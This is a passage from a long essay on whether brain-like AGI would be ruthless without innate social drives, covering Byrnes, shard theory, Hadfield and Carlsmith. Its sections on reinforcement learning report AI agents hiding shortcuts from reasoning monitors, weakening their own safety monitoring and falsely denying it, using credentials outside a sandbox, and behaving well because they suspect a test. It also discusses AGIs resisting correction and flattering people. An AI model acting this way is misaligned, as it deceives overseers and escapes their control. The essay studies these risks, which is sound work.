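Reporting the better roll is a mild form of cheating, since the student did roll that number. Students in countries with more rule-breaking behaved, on average, roughly as if they were reporting the better roll. The estimated share of completely honest students averaged 49%, ranged from 4% to 87% across countries, and was lower where rule-breaking was more common. The share who always claimed the maximum averaged 16% and was not clearly related to how common rule-breaking was.

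These results don't prove that corruption makes people dishonest, because the countries also differ in wealth and in many other ways. The index is a poor guide to individual groups. Switzerland has very little corruption, but the students in Zurich claimed 3.52 on average, almost the same as students in the more corrupt countries. *What Deters Crime?* reports that in a similar task in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States, cheating was limited in every country and differed little between them.

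Larger differences appear outside the laboratory. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel studied United Nations diplomats in New York, whose immunity let them ignore parking fines until 2002. Diplomats from Norway and Sweden had no unpaid tickets, while those from Kuwait had about 250 per diplomat each year. All of them faced the same lack of punishment in the same city, so the difference probably came from norms they had brought from home. Unpaid tickets fell by about 98% when the city started taking away the licence plates of offenders' cars, so many of the diplomats had evidently known the rule already.

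### Is the motive learned as well as the rule?

People must learn what most norms require, since no gene could specify how to queue or where to park. It's less clear whether they also learn to care about norms.

This motive appears early, which suggests that it is partly innate. Odouard and colleagues cite research by Marco Schmidt and others in which young children treated actions they had merely observed as the right way to do things, and objected when somebody did them differently. The results from the 23 countries also support this view. If corrupt societies failed to teach people to care about norms, many more of their students should have claimed the maximum. Instead, most seem to have had a limit, though a looser one. Twin studies also suggest that genes affect how much guilt children feel.

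The evidence doesn't rule out learning, however. Children everywhere receive praise and blame for years, so a motive they all learned would also turn up in every country. A student's claim also doesn't show whether they care less about honesty than someone elsewhere or have learned a laxer idea of what counts as lying.

I think the most plausible view is that people inherit a readiness to care about norms, and that their society determines which norms they care about and affects how much. If so, internalised norms depend on innate social drives and aren't an independent reason to expect restraint. An AGI without those drives might learn all the rules of a very honest society without caring about any of them.

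### What holds a society together?

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, places more weight on the rules and less on individual motives. In her talk *Alignment is social* (2025), she argues that people's values come largely from shared institutions that classify conduct as acceptable or unacceptable. These include courts and parliaments, but also the fireside discussions in which hunter-gatherers settle whether someone behaved badly. Such institutions let people predict what others will punish. People then help punish it, partly because others might punish them if they didn't.

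Hadfield calls the ability to work out a group's norms "normative competence". A person who arrived in an unfamiliar village could soon learn what its people approve of by watching them, and Hadfield wants AI systems to have the same ability. A fixed list of values wouldn't be enough, because norms vary between groups and change over time. A written constitution has a similar problem, because phrases such as "due process" mean little without courts to decide what they require.

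Byrnes thinks institutions work only because nearly everyone cares about norms. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he asks what it would take to design a government on the assumption that anyone might be a thief or a traitor. Under that assumption, a homeowner couldn't trust the company that installed the burglar alarm, or the people who vouched for the company. Cryptocurrency developers have tried to build organisations that need no trust, but in his view these have achieved little outside cryptocurrency. He also argues that a good constitution doesn't quickly make a corrupt country well governed, because its people also have to acquire the right norms.

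These accounts are more compatible than they look, because Hadfield explains how people come to agree on which conduct to punish, while Byrnes explains why they bother to punish it. They disagree mainly about what would happen if nobody cared about norms. On Hadfield's account, fear of punishment might keep a system going for a long time, since each person has a reason to punish as long as everyone else does. But a large group could switch sides together, an objection Byrnes also raised against Barnett. For example, if each soldier in an army obeys a court only because he expects the others to obey, the army can overthrow the court once the soldiers have agreed on a coup.

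### Testing the 99% figure

Byrnes doesn't cite a survey or an experiment for his estimate that about 99% of people care about norms for their own sake. He describes the rest as sociopaths and similar people. In studies that used Hare's checklist, 1.2% of adults had psychopathy, which would leave about 99%. The estimate from other studies was 5.4%, which would leave about 95%.

A low rate of psychopathy doesn't show that everyone else is strongly motivated by norms. About 30% of Gächter and colleagues' participants would never follow the traffic-light rule, and roughly one in five students in Zurich lied as much as they could. Some of these people surely care about other norms, such as those against violence, so the figures don't refute Byrnes if he means only that 99% of people care about some norms to some degree. But they make it hard to believe that nearly everyone will follow a norm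 "no matter what the norm is". The figures also cover only whether people follow norms, and people may be less willing to enforce norms when they lose something by doing so.

However, institutions may need far less than 99%. Suppose a corrupt contractor has to bribe all five officials who approve a building, and any honest official would expose the scheme.

| Share of officials who would refuse a bribe | Chance that all five accept |
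|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 70% | 1 in 410 |
| 20% | 1 in 3 |
| 0% | certain |

With 70% of officials honest, the scheme nearly always fails, so a well-designed institution can work well even if people are only moderately honest. This supports Hadfield's emphasis on institutions. The calculation optimistically assumes that the officials decide independently, but rule-breaking spreads and contractors can choose whom to approach. Byrnes's worry about AI doesn't depend on whether the human figure is 99% or 70%. He expects the figure for AGIs to be zero unless their programmers change that, and if no officials are honest, having five of them protects a building no better than having one.

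### Artificial agents that learn norms from punishment

Researchers have built simple artificial societies in which we can examine the agents' reward functions directly. In a 2022 study, Raphael Köster and colleagues at DeepMind let reinforcement learning agents collect berries in a simulated landscape. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm was delayed, so the agents had trouble linking it to the berry. They learned to avoid the berry more successfully when eating it was taboo and other agents could punish those who did.

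Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, improved the group's results further. The extra rule was pointless in itself, but it gave agents more practice at recognising and punishing offenders, which made them better at enforcing the useful rule. Hadfield, who worked on the study, calls such norms "silly rules" and thinks they help keep human groups stable.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky and colleagues (2021) tried to get agents to develop their own norms. Groups often have several ways to cooperate, and members may disagree about which is best. Each agent could see every punishment in its society and used these to learn to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. The researchers also gave each agent a motive to punish in agreement with the group. With these additions, the agents developed shared norms.

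These agents do learn norms, but we have little reason to think they would obey them for long without punishment. Suppose that a harmless berry is worth 4 to an agent, and that eating it carries a 60% chance of a punishment worth −10. Eating it is then worth 4 − 6 = −2 on average, so the agent learns to leave it alone. If the punishment stops, eating the berry is worth 4 again. An agent that never tries another one won't discover this, and may keep avoiding it out of habit, as Owen did at the red light. But if the agent does try more, and corrects its estimate by a fifth of the error each time, the estimate will rise from −2 to −0.8 after one berry and to 0.16 after two, which gives it a reason to keep eating them.

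A brain-like AGI would probably give up the taboo even sooner, because it could plan with a model of the world. If it learned that the punishers had left, it could work out that the berry was worth 4 without tasting one. Normative competence could even make a ruthless AGI more dangerous, because an agent that can predict what people will punish can also tell which rules nobody enforces.

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents are a partial exception, because their programmers gave them one social motive, a reward for punishing what the group disapproves of. An agent would keep that motive even if nobody punished it for failing to punish others. But the motive concerns other agents' behaviour. Unlike Lucia's conscience, it doesn't make the agent's own plan to break a rule unpleasant.

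### A language model that knew better

Today's language models also sometimes fail to act on norms they can state. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a model that had taken harmful actions against a real software project during a security test. The institute later replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. This didn't make the model attack less often, even though when the institute asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

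People also do things they call wrong, so the gap between words and actions isn't unique to machines. This model also wasn't a brain-like agent. It learned much of what it knows by imitating human text, and its failure may have causes that wouldn't apply to the kind of AGI Byrnes describes. Such an AGI could probably answer questions about what people consider harmful equally well, because those questions would test only its knowledge of our norms.

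## The objection that reward learning does not make agents ruthless

The explanations so far assume that people would be ruthless if nothing restrained them. Some researchers think this misunderstands how learning from reward works. If they are right, ordinary kindness doesn't need much explaining, and a brain-like AGI might turn out fairly decent without special effort. People are their main example of reward learners that aren't ruthless, and today's language models look like a second one.

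### How shard theory explains kindness

In 2022 the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how people develop values. A shard is an influence on someone's decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was working, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. Suppose Nadia tells Sam a joke and his smile brings her a reward. Her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to spend the evening with him. Machine learning researchers call this step credit assignment. After many such evenings, Nadia has a friendship shard that affects what she does when Sam is around.

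None of Nadia's thoughts has to be about reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes someone eating pizza with friends. The taste brings reward, which strengthens thoughts like "The pizza shop is nearby". A person who was thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" would become slightly more interested in reward for its own sake, but Turner expects this to be a minor motive for most people.

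We can set out the argument as five premises:

1. Reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that came before it, and makes them more likely in similar situations.
2. Those thoughts are mostly about things in the world, such as friends and food, and seldom about reward.
3. An agent that learns this way therefore comes to value many different things, each in certain situations, and doesn't mainly pursue reward.
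4. People have many of their rewarding experiences with other people, so other people are among the things they come to value.
5. An agent that already values something tends to avoid experiences that would make it stop.

If all five are true, simple rewards and ordinary experience are enough to make people kind and keep them that way.

This challenges the claim that a learner turns "lying is bad" into "getting caught lying is bad". When a mother praises her son for admitting that he broke a vase, the praise strengthens what he was just thinking about, which is telling the truth. Pope and Turner compare shards to bidders for or against a plan. A shard for honesty would bid against a lie whether or not anyone could discover it, much like the penalty of 5 on the plan in the lying example. Because shards depend on context, the theory can also explain a man who never lies to his wife but cheats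 on his taxes.

### Why an agent might ignore its reward button

Turner imagines a person training a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot eventually learns what the button does and could press it itself. But doing so would strengthen its habit of pressing buttons, and a robot that cares about putting trash away can foresee that it would then put away less, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks people usually avoid addiction for the same reason, since they care about things like their dogs and can see that addiction would make them care less.

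A critic might reply that training favours whichever agents get the most reward, so it must eventually produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, yet few people make that their main goal. Training that favours reward also favours everything that reliably goes with it. If the robot always works in a blue room, the critic's argument would equally imply that it should learn to want blue walls.

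Textbook proofs that a learner will find the most rewarding behaviour assume that it explores thoroughly, so they don't show that reward learning makes people ruthless either. People can't try every possible action, because some would kill them. Someone who has never taken cocaine, for example, has not learned to want it, however rewarding it would be.

These are good reasons to doubt that every reward learner becomes obsessed with reward, but much weaker reasons to expect kindness, because a ruthless agent can have any goal. A robot that wants tidy streets rather than reward might still push a pedestrian into the road to reach a piece of litter. The argument against ruthlessness therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, that ordinary experience teaches agents to value other people.

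The smile example assumes part of what that premise needs to explain. If Sam's smile is rewarding because genes made smiles rewarding, Nadia already has a simple innate social drive. Defenders of shard theory could say she learned to like smiles because smiling people fed her when she was a baby. But then they would need to explain why she still likes smiles now that she buys her own food.

The scope of Turner's argument is also in doubt. In 2023 he added a note saying that his essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly after reward without using a model of the world to plan. People plan with such a model, and a brain-like AGI would too. A planner that has learned to predict reward can search for the plan with the highest predicted reward, even if it has never tried that plan. Turner had considered a few model-based systems and thought the main lessons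 still held, but *when is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward.

Another criticism, from ErisApprentice's *Shard Theory* (2024), draws on research in psychology and neuroscience. Shard theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but the theory neglects "top-down" influences that may make values less tied to particular situations. For example, a woman who decides she wants to be an honest person may start pointing out when restaurants undercharge her, though nobody has ever rewarded her for it.

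### Why unrewarded kindness might fade

Byrnes agrees with much of shard theory, including that people come to want the things they were thinking about when reward arrived, and that an agent needn't want reward itself. His main objection is that learning continues after a desire forms. In *Social drives 1*, he argues that the brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) distinguishes two kinds of learning that go on throughout life. One updates beliefs. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns a fact but wants the same things as before. The other updates desires, as when a person tries a new hobby, enjoys it and wants to do it again. This second kind of learning can also remove desires. People with depression may stop wanting to do things they used to love because those things have become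 unpleasant.

Suppose Nadia grew up helping everyone and has no innate social drives. Each time she helps someone, she loses 1 in effort, and if the person returns the favour, she gains 4. Half of her neighbours return favours, but only one stranger in ten does.

| Who she helps | Average worth without a social drive | With 0.8 added for believing she made someone happy |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 | 1.8 |
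| Strangers | 0.1 × 4 − 1 = −0.6 | 0.2 |

Without the extra 0.8, she gradually stops wanting to help strangers but keeps helping her neighbours, because only that is still rewarding. Byrnes makes the same objection to the idea that empathy is a by-product of learning.

The fifth premise of shard theory offers a possible answer, because people do sometimes protect their desires from change. Byrnes has never smoked, for example, because he doesn't want to become addicted. He also imagines a man midway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who turns down a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. Perhaps kind people similarly avoid acting selfishly so that they don't learn to enjoy it.

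This works better for cigarettes than for kindness. A person can avoid learning to like cigarettes by never smoking one, but Nadia learns by helping strangers that they don't repay her. The more she acts on her desire to help, the more evidence her brain gets against it. She would have to notice the desire fading and find some way to preserve it, which is hard for a human being.

An AGI might find it easier to stop its desires from updating, because it could change its own code. The outcome would then depend on which desires it happened to learn first. This would be good if it had already learned to be kind, but a callous AGI could use the same method to resist correction.

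The fact that most adults are still kind after decades of experience doesn't refute the idea of unlearning. Byrnes would say that Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward keep rewarding their kindness. To separate the two theories, we would need to see whether kindness lasted in people who had learned it but lacked those drives. Psychopathy is a poor test because people with it may never have learned kindness.

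### Too much updating, or too little

If constant learning gradually removes an AGI's good desires, developers could try switching off the part that updates desires once the AGI has good ones. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* discusses the risks of updating desires too much or too little.

Too much updating makes an AGI's desires match its reward function so closely that they also match the reward function's mistakes. If the reward function includes people's positive feedback, the AGI may learn to want that feedback by any means, and could kidnap people's families to force them to give it. Too little updating leaves the AGI with desires that may no longer make sense as it learns more about the world. Suppose it wants to be helpful and meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist. Talking him out of his faith might be helpful in some ways and harmful in others. A person would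 think about it until one answer felt right, relying on social instincts that the AGI might not have.

Stopping early also assumes that an AGI learns the good desire before the bad one. Byrnes thinks the opposite is more likely with honesty, because "don't get caught" is closer to what a learner observes than "don't mislead". This contradicts the shard theorist's account of the boy with the broken vase, who was thinking about the truth when his mother praised him. The praise could have strengthened either "tell the truth" or "tell Mum what she wants to hear", and one example isn't enough to determine which. His later experience could distinguish the two if some truths made his mother angry and some lies pleased her.

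Byrnes also used a thought experiment to ask why his own compassion doesn't wear away. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust will get into the eye of an alien in a part of the universe he can never see, and 100,000 people will be spared HIV. Nobody will know, so he presses it. The offer gets worse each day, and by the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens to get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, but an AGI in a laboratory may go on to break larger rules if it gains from breaking small ones without getting caught.

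In 2025 he attributed much of the difference to a lack of updating. The part of his brain that recognises people learns only when somebody is physically present, so thinking about distant victims doesn't teach it to ignore them. In July 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he wrote that he had overstated this connection. Too little updating by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion, not niceness. Someone terrified of harmless garden spiders may see thousands of them and stay terrified, because the fear makes every encounter unpleasant. His reward function protects the aliens because it responds to his belief about whether they are happy.

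This correction also weakens the case for shard theory. Even if people's early desires were hard to unlearn, cruelty and fear would persist as well as kindness. We would still have to explain why so many people developed kind desires.

One reader of *Perils* argued instead that people learn much of their morality from culture. Few people before the eighteenth century thought they should care equally about everyone's suffering, but some now feel this strongly because they have spent years among others who argue for it. Byrnes accepts that culture matters, but thinks such movements draw on compassion that people already have. The history shows that culture can greatly change whom people care about, but not that it could create concern in an agent that started with none.

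### What language models get from copying people

Language models are harder for the pessimist to dismiss, because they are usually polite and helpful despite having had no childhood and no human instincts. Byrnes agrees that recent models have mostly not schemed against us. He attributes this to pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, in which a model learns to predict human text.

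Suppose a language model is trained on a story in which "She found a stranger's wallet and decided to" is followed by "return". The model learns to give "return" a high probability after words like these. When someone later asks it to continue a similar story, it picks the next word according to those probabilities, so it usually writes "return". The prediction has become the model's own behaviour, although nothing rewarded it for honesty. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

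A model that learns to imitate human text can also learn human restraint. When people in ordinary text are kind, their kindness usually isn't part of a plot, so a model that imitates them well will usually carry on being kind. But human text also contains insults and villains, and the model is an imperfect copy that may not generalise as a person would.

Byrnes says brains can't learn in this way. When Nadia hears Sam speak, her brain predicts sounds, but for her to speak, it has to send commands to her larynx and tongue. No simple rule turns a prediction of someone else's voice into those commands. In his view, she copies people only when something makes her want to, whereas a language model needs no such desire to copy text.

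So the good behaviour of language models is evidence against the claim that all capable AI is ruthless, but it is weak evidence about how brain-like AGI would behave. It doesn't support shard theory much either, because the models didn't learn this behaviour mainly from reward.

### Going beyond human knowledge

Byrnes thinks developers will have to give up the safety that comes from imitation. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) describes two possibilities. If language models continue to get their abilities mainly by imitating people, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and someone will eventually build superintelligence another way. If developers do get language models that far, they will do it by making the models search for whatever actions achieve a goal. Byrnes expects ruthlessness by default in both cases.

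The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are a serious test of the claim about human knowledge. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is extremely hard. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems that the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026).

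In September, OpenAI's agents had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours. That case is less clear evidence of originality, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. But the other results show that AI can now go well beyond what any human knew in at least one field.

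The implications for Byrnes's argument depend on how the models acquired the ability. His *Foom & Doom 2* gives a partly invented example of a difficult proof. An untrained model would have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing it. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total increase.

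A proof that nobody has written could be very different. Suppose it needs ten unusual steps, and a model that only imitates has a 1% chance of making each one. It would succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, so 10,000 copies making one attempt each would almost certainly fail. If reinforcement learning raised the chance of each step to 50%, each attempt would be about 10¹⁷ times more likely to succeed. A copy would then succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, and the 10,000 copies would find the proof about ten times.

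If the real proofs came mainly from imitation, Byrnes's first possibility is wrong. Models could go far beyond human knowledge while keeping much of the restraint they copied, and developers would have less reason to build a brain-like AGI. Some evidence suggests that pretraining, the stage in which models learn by imitation, has improved. METR calculated in November 2026 that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its models predict unseen text, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years.

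If the proofs came mainly from reinforcement learning, language models have already moved some way towards Byrnes's second possibility, and he would expect them to become more ruthless. But mathematics may be an unusually safe place to start, because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs and proving a theorem doesn't involve other people to deceive. An AI that learned to run companies by being rewarded for profits would find many chances to gain by misleading people.

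Byrnes could also answer that a few months of proofs are not a full test. When readers challenged him, he proposed sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He doubts that they would develop whole new sciences, as humanity did. He thinks a model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying category theory, but not the way the person changed during that month. One reader replied that a good imitation of people would include their ability to invent.

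The autumn results make his doubt less convincing, since inventing a new construction is part of what the sealed models would have to do. But the results don't show whether models could keep building on their own discoveries for centuries. Byrnes thinks they would have to keep learning from some measure of success to do this, and that what they had copied from people would gradually lose its influence. Developers might prevent that loss by continuing to train the models' character along with their abilities, but nobody has tried this for anywhere near that long.

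### Does more reinforcement learning make models less scrupulous?

*Foom & Doom 2* explains why Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to do harm. In a hypothetical example, 60% of a model's behaviour after pretraining is nice and would stay nice, 3% is nice only until a chance for betrayal comes along, and 37% is rude or incoherent. Training on human feedback removes the rude or incoherent behaviour. The people giving feedback can't tell the other two kinds apart, so both grow in proportion, to about 95% and 5%. The developers then reward the model for completing difficult tasks by any method that works. Byrnes expects this to increase the share of treacherous behaviour, though he thinks better training could make the increase smaller.

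Some recent evidence supports him. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is close to "don't get caught", although the penalty fell on what the model wrote as well as what it did. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports two cases in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it.

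Other evidence points the opposite way. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

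The large fall from 39% to 3.1% is hard to reconcile with the idea that models must become less scrupulous as they become more capable. But in each of these comparisons, the models differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may still make models more ruthless while other parts of their training more than offset the effect.

The models may also behave well because they suspect a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A ruthless agent would also behave well if it suspected a test, so this suspicion makes a good score less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that a model would behave worse elsewhere.

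### Safe motives that are not human

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI could be safe even if its motives were very unlike ours. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, which is part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that current methods will produce AIs with strange drives and that such AIs will eventually destroy us.

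Carlsmith accepts that an AI's motives may be strange, and that letting an AI with slightly wrong goals reshape the whole future would be disastrous. But he thinks developers should aim for something easier, an AI that follows instructions and reliably refuses to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. He compares this to software that recognises cats in photographs, which can make mistakes no person would make and still be reliable enough to use.

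The refusal would have to concern the action itself. An AI that wanted to minimize the total number of lies might tell one now to prevent five later. Carlsmith would prefer an AI that checks whether its own action would be a lie and, if so, doesn't take it. Such an AI could still pursue long-term results when instructed to, such as making a company profitable within the law, and it would treat the legal limit as part of the instruction rather than as an obstacle to profit.

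Carlsmith acknowledges that the two parts of that instruction conflict. An AI that tries hard enough to make money will look for harmful methods that its scruples don't cover. Suppose there are 100 ways to seize power and the AI has ten scruples, each independently ruling out a fifth of them. About 11 ways remain, since 100 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 10.7. If security measures had already reduced the 100 ways to five, the same scruples would leave about 0.5 on average. He therefore wants developers to limit what AIs can do as well as shape what they want, and he is more hopeful about moderately capable AIs than about superintelligence.

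Strange motives also make it harder to predict how an AI will act in new situations. Carlsmith thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives might work, but he calls it extremely dangerous. If people have to do it, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

If he is right, a brain-like AGI might not need sympathy or pride, because a dependable aversion to certain actions could restrain it. But much of his optimism comes from how well current models behave, and he notes that they learn human ideas such as honesty very early, from human text. A brain-like AGI could learn the same ideas by reading, but it would not start out by imitating people who act on them. Its developers would have to use its reward function to make it averse to dishonest actions. If that function penalised only the lies they caught, the AGI would learn not to get caught.

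## Building human-like social drives into a machine

A brain-like AGI would have innate social drives if its programmers managed to write them into its reward function, and it might then also start to care about norms. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since August 2025 that AI needs "maternal instincts". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) quotes him as saying we have to make it "care about us more than it cares about itself". *Position Paper* (2025) similarly recommends giving AGIs inborn characteristics that make them easier to align with human aims. The main difficulty is turning these proposals into code.

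Byrnes published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* in July 2026, after four months of work on this problem. He wouldn't copy every human drive. In his theory, people enjoy an enemy's suffering because their brains have a friend-or-enemy setting, and programmers could keep that setting on "friend". An AGI without spite could still stop a bully out of sympathy for the victim. But Byrnes thinks we understand other people's feelings by briefly echoing them, so an AGI that had never felt spite might misread spiteful people. He suggests it may need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

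### Three ingredients

Suppose an AGI works in a hospital where a patient called Rosa has burnt her hand. Byrnes thinks three things have to happen before her pain can feel bad to the AGI.

First, the AGI needs concepts of human feelings that its reward function can read. It will learn what pain is anyway, because this helps it predict what people do, but the concept will be one unlabelled pattern among millions. Byrnes considers three ways to label it:

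- Programmers could copy the brain. They would give the AGI emotions of its own, and it would recognise Rosa's pain by its resemblance to them, as Nadia recognises Sam's sadness in Byrnes's theory. This requires a detailed model of human emotions and moods, which nobody has.
- They could let the AGI watch a great deal of video of people, then look inside its network for the pattern that stands for pain and label it. Byrnes leans towards this method. Its main weakness is that the AGI keeps learning, so the pattern may not mean the same thing a year later.
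- They could write the concepts by hand. Byrnes thinks this is close to incoherent. A list of feelings is easy to write, but the AGI also has to know how pain relates to burns, winces, brave jokes and everything else, and it can only learn that.

Second, the AGI has to use these concepts when it thinks about people. It could understand pain perfectly and still treat Rosa as a set of readings on a chart. The only plausible solution Byrnes sees is to copy the brain again. Programmers can already build detectors for faces and voices, which would signal when the AGI is paying attention to a person. A small reward for that attention would make the AGI less likely to look away.

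Detectors like these would miss anyone who didn't look or sound like a person. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) tried recognising agents by their behaviour instead. They trained one program to collect food on a small grid and another to reach the edge. A third program started with what the food collector had learned and observed the edge seeker alongside a decoy that moved at random. The third program learned to imitate the edge seeker, so it had evidently distinguished the agent with a goal from the decoy. The world was tiny, with one real agent, and the program did no more than recognise it. Kuhn and colleagues leave making such a program act on another agent's goals to future work.

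Third, thoughts about people's feelings have to produce reward. Byrnes thinks video could teach an AGI sympathy but not a desire for approval, because nobody in a video is thinking about the AGI. It would have to learn that desire from live people, who might give it a problem and say "great!" when it solved it. Programmers could use video recognition to choose whose approval mattered to the AGI. The risk is that the AGI would learn to want to hear "great" regardless of how it got people to say it.

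### Forced pleasure

Byrnes expects an AGI with only Sympathy Reward to be ruthless about maximizing people's pleasure. It might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or even replace humanity with something that could feel more pleasure.

He thinks Approval Reward counteracts this in people, because we take pride in respecting what others want. He argues that a safe balance between the two should exist, though he doesn't know where it is. Extremely strong sympathy would override everything else and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should influence behavior without dominating it.

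However, a balance between sympathy and pride that is safe with one patient may not be safe with a thousand. Suppose that drugging Rosa against her will would raise her pleasure from 3 to 10, that the AGI values each point of pleasure at 0.5, and that it loses 5 in pride when it commits a forbidden act. Drugging her is worth 7 × 0.5 − 5 = −1.5, so it leaves her alone. If it could drug 1,000 such patients at once through the water supply, and lost pride for only one forbidden act, the plan would be worth 3,500 − 5 = 3,495, so it would drug them. People are partly safe from this because they don't add up their sympathy across victims. An AGI might, so its loss of pride would need to grow with the number of people it wronged.

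Gentler kinds of care can also go wrong. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the danger that powerful AI will spoil people and make them passive. It argues that good caregiving aims to produce people who can care for things themselves.

### Flattery and manipulation

Approval Reward has its own dangers. Byrnes expects that an AGI would flatter people if it wanted their immediate approval, and brainwash them if it wanted their eventual approval. An AGI that craved admiration might even alter human brains so they could admire it more than any brain can today.

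The AGI would need more than pride in being helpful as most people understand the word. We seldom call someone kind or helpful if they keep telling us we're wrong after we've asked them to drop the subject. An AGI that shared this idea of helpfulness might let a doctor go on believing in a treatment that didn't work.

Byrnes hopes that pride doesn't always depend on what real people think. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. They can't brainwash a cartoon character into liking them, so they can satisfy this motive only by acting in ways the character would approve of. An AGI with this motive would have less reason to manipulate real people.

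### Caring about the wrong beings

An AGI could also care about too few beings or too many. If it didn't recognise people as deserving sympathy, it might treat us as we treat bacteria. If it felt sorry for teddy bears, it might spend resources on them that people needed. People also change their minds about what deserves sympathy. Byrnes gives the example of someone who regards bees as little machines until their friends start to care about bees.

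One reader of his notes raised the subtler possibility that the AGI cares about everyone but much less about people who are far away or think differently. If its concern falls with the square of distance, someone ten times as far away as Rosa would matter a hundredth as much as she does. If concern falls with the fourth power, they would matter one ten-thousandth as much. Both AGIs might be equally gentle with Rosa, so nobody could tell them apart by testing them in her hospital.

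Byrnes would tune the AGI to care about people and not animals, and he expects it to treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He adds that people mostly want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. But the treatment of chickens on factory farms suggests that people often accept cruelty when kindness would require a sacrifice, and an AGI that deferred to them would accept it too.

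### Slow erosion of good motives

Byrnes also worries that desires about outcomes could slowly wear down pride in honesty and other virtues. Suppose the hospital AGI wants people to feel pleasure but is too proud to drug anyone without consent. It could recommend a mild mood drug to patients who ask for one. As the drug became more common, more people would ask, and the AGI could recommend something stronger. After 50 years, almost everyone might be on a drug drip, even though the AGI had never broken the norms of the time.

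Byrnes argues both sides of this in an imaginary debate. The optimist replies that an AGI that took pride in respecting people could also look ahead, so it would notice where its advice was leading and object. The optimist adds that human culture drifts partly because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful AGI could plan. The pessimist answers that the AGI would still face trade-offs between acting well now and bringing about a good future, and nothing guarantees which it would choose. Byrnes concludes that erosion is a real risk but not inevitable.

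### Two ways to become proud of something

Much depends on what the AGI takes pride in. Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In what he calls the "person-first" case, the people Bob admires love wine, so he takes it up and feels proud when he imagines them watching. In the "desire-first" case, Bob loves the taste, comes to admire other wine enthusiasts, and then feels proud to be the kind of person they would admire.

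The person-first route looks easier to build, since programmers could choose whom the AGI admired. Suppose they chose an honest man called Hugh. Hugh would approve of some things because they were honest and of others because they only seemed honest, and both kinds would have his approval in common. Byrnes thinks that, as with "don't get caught", the AGI would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest.

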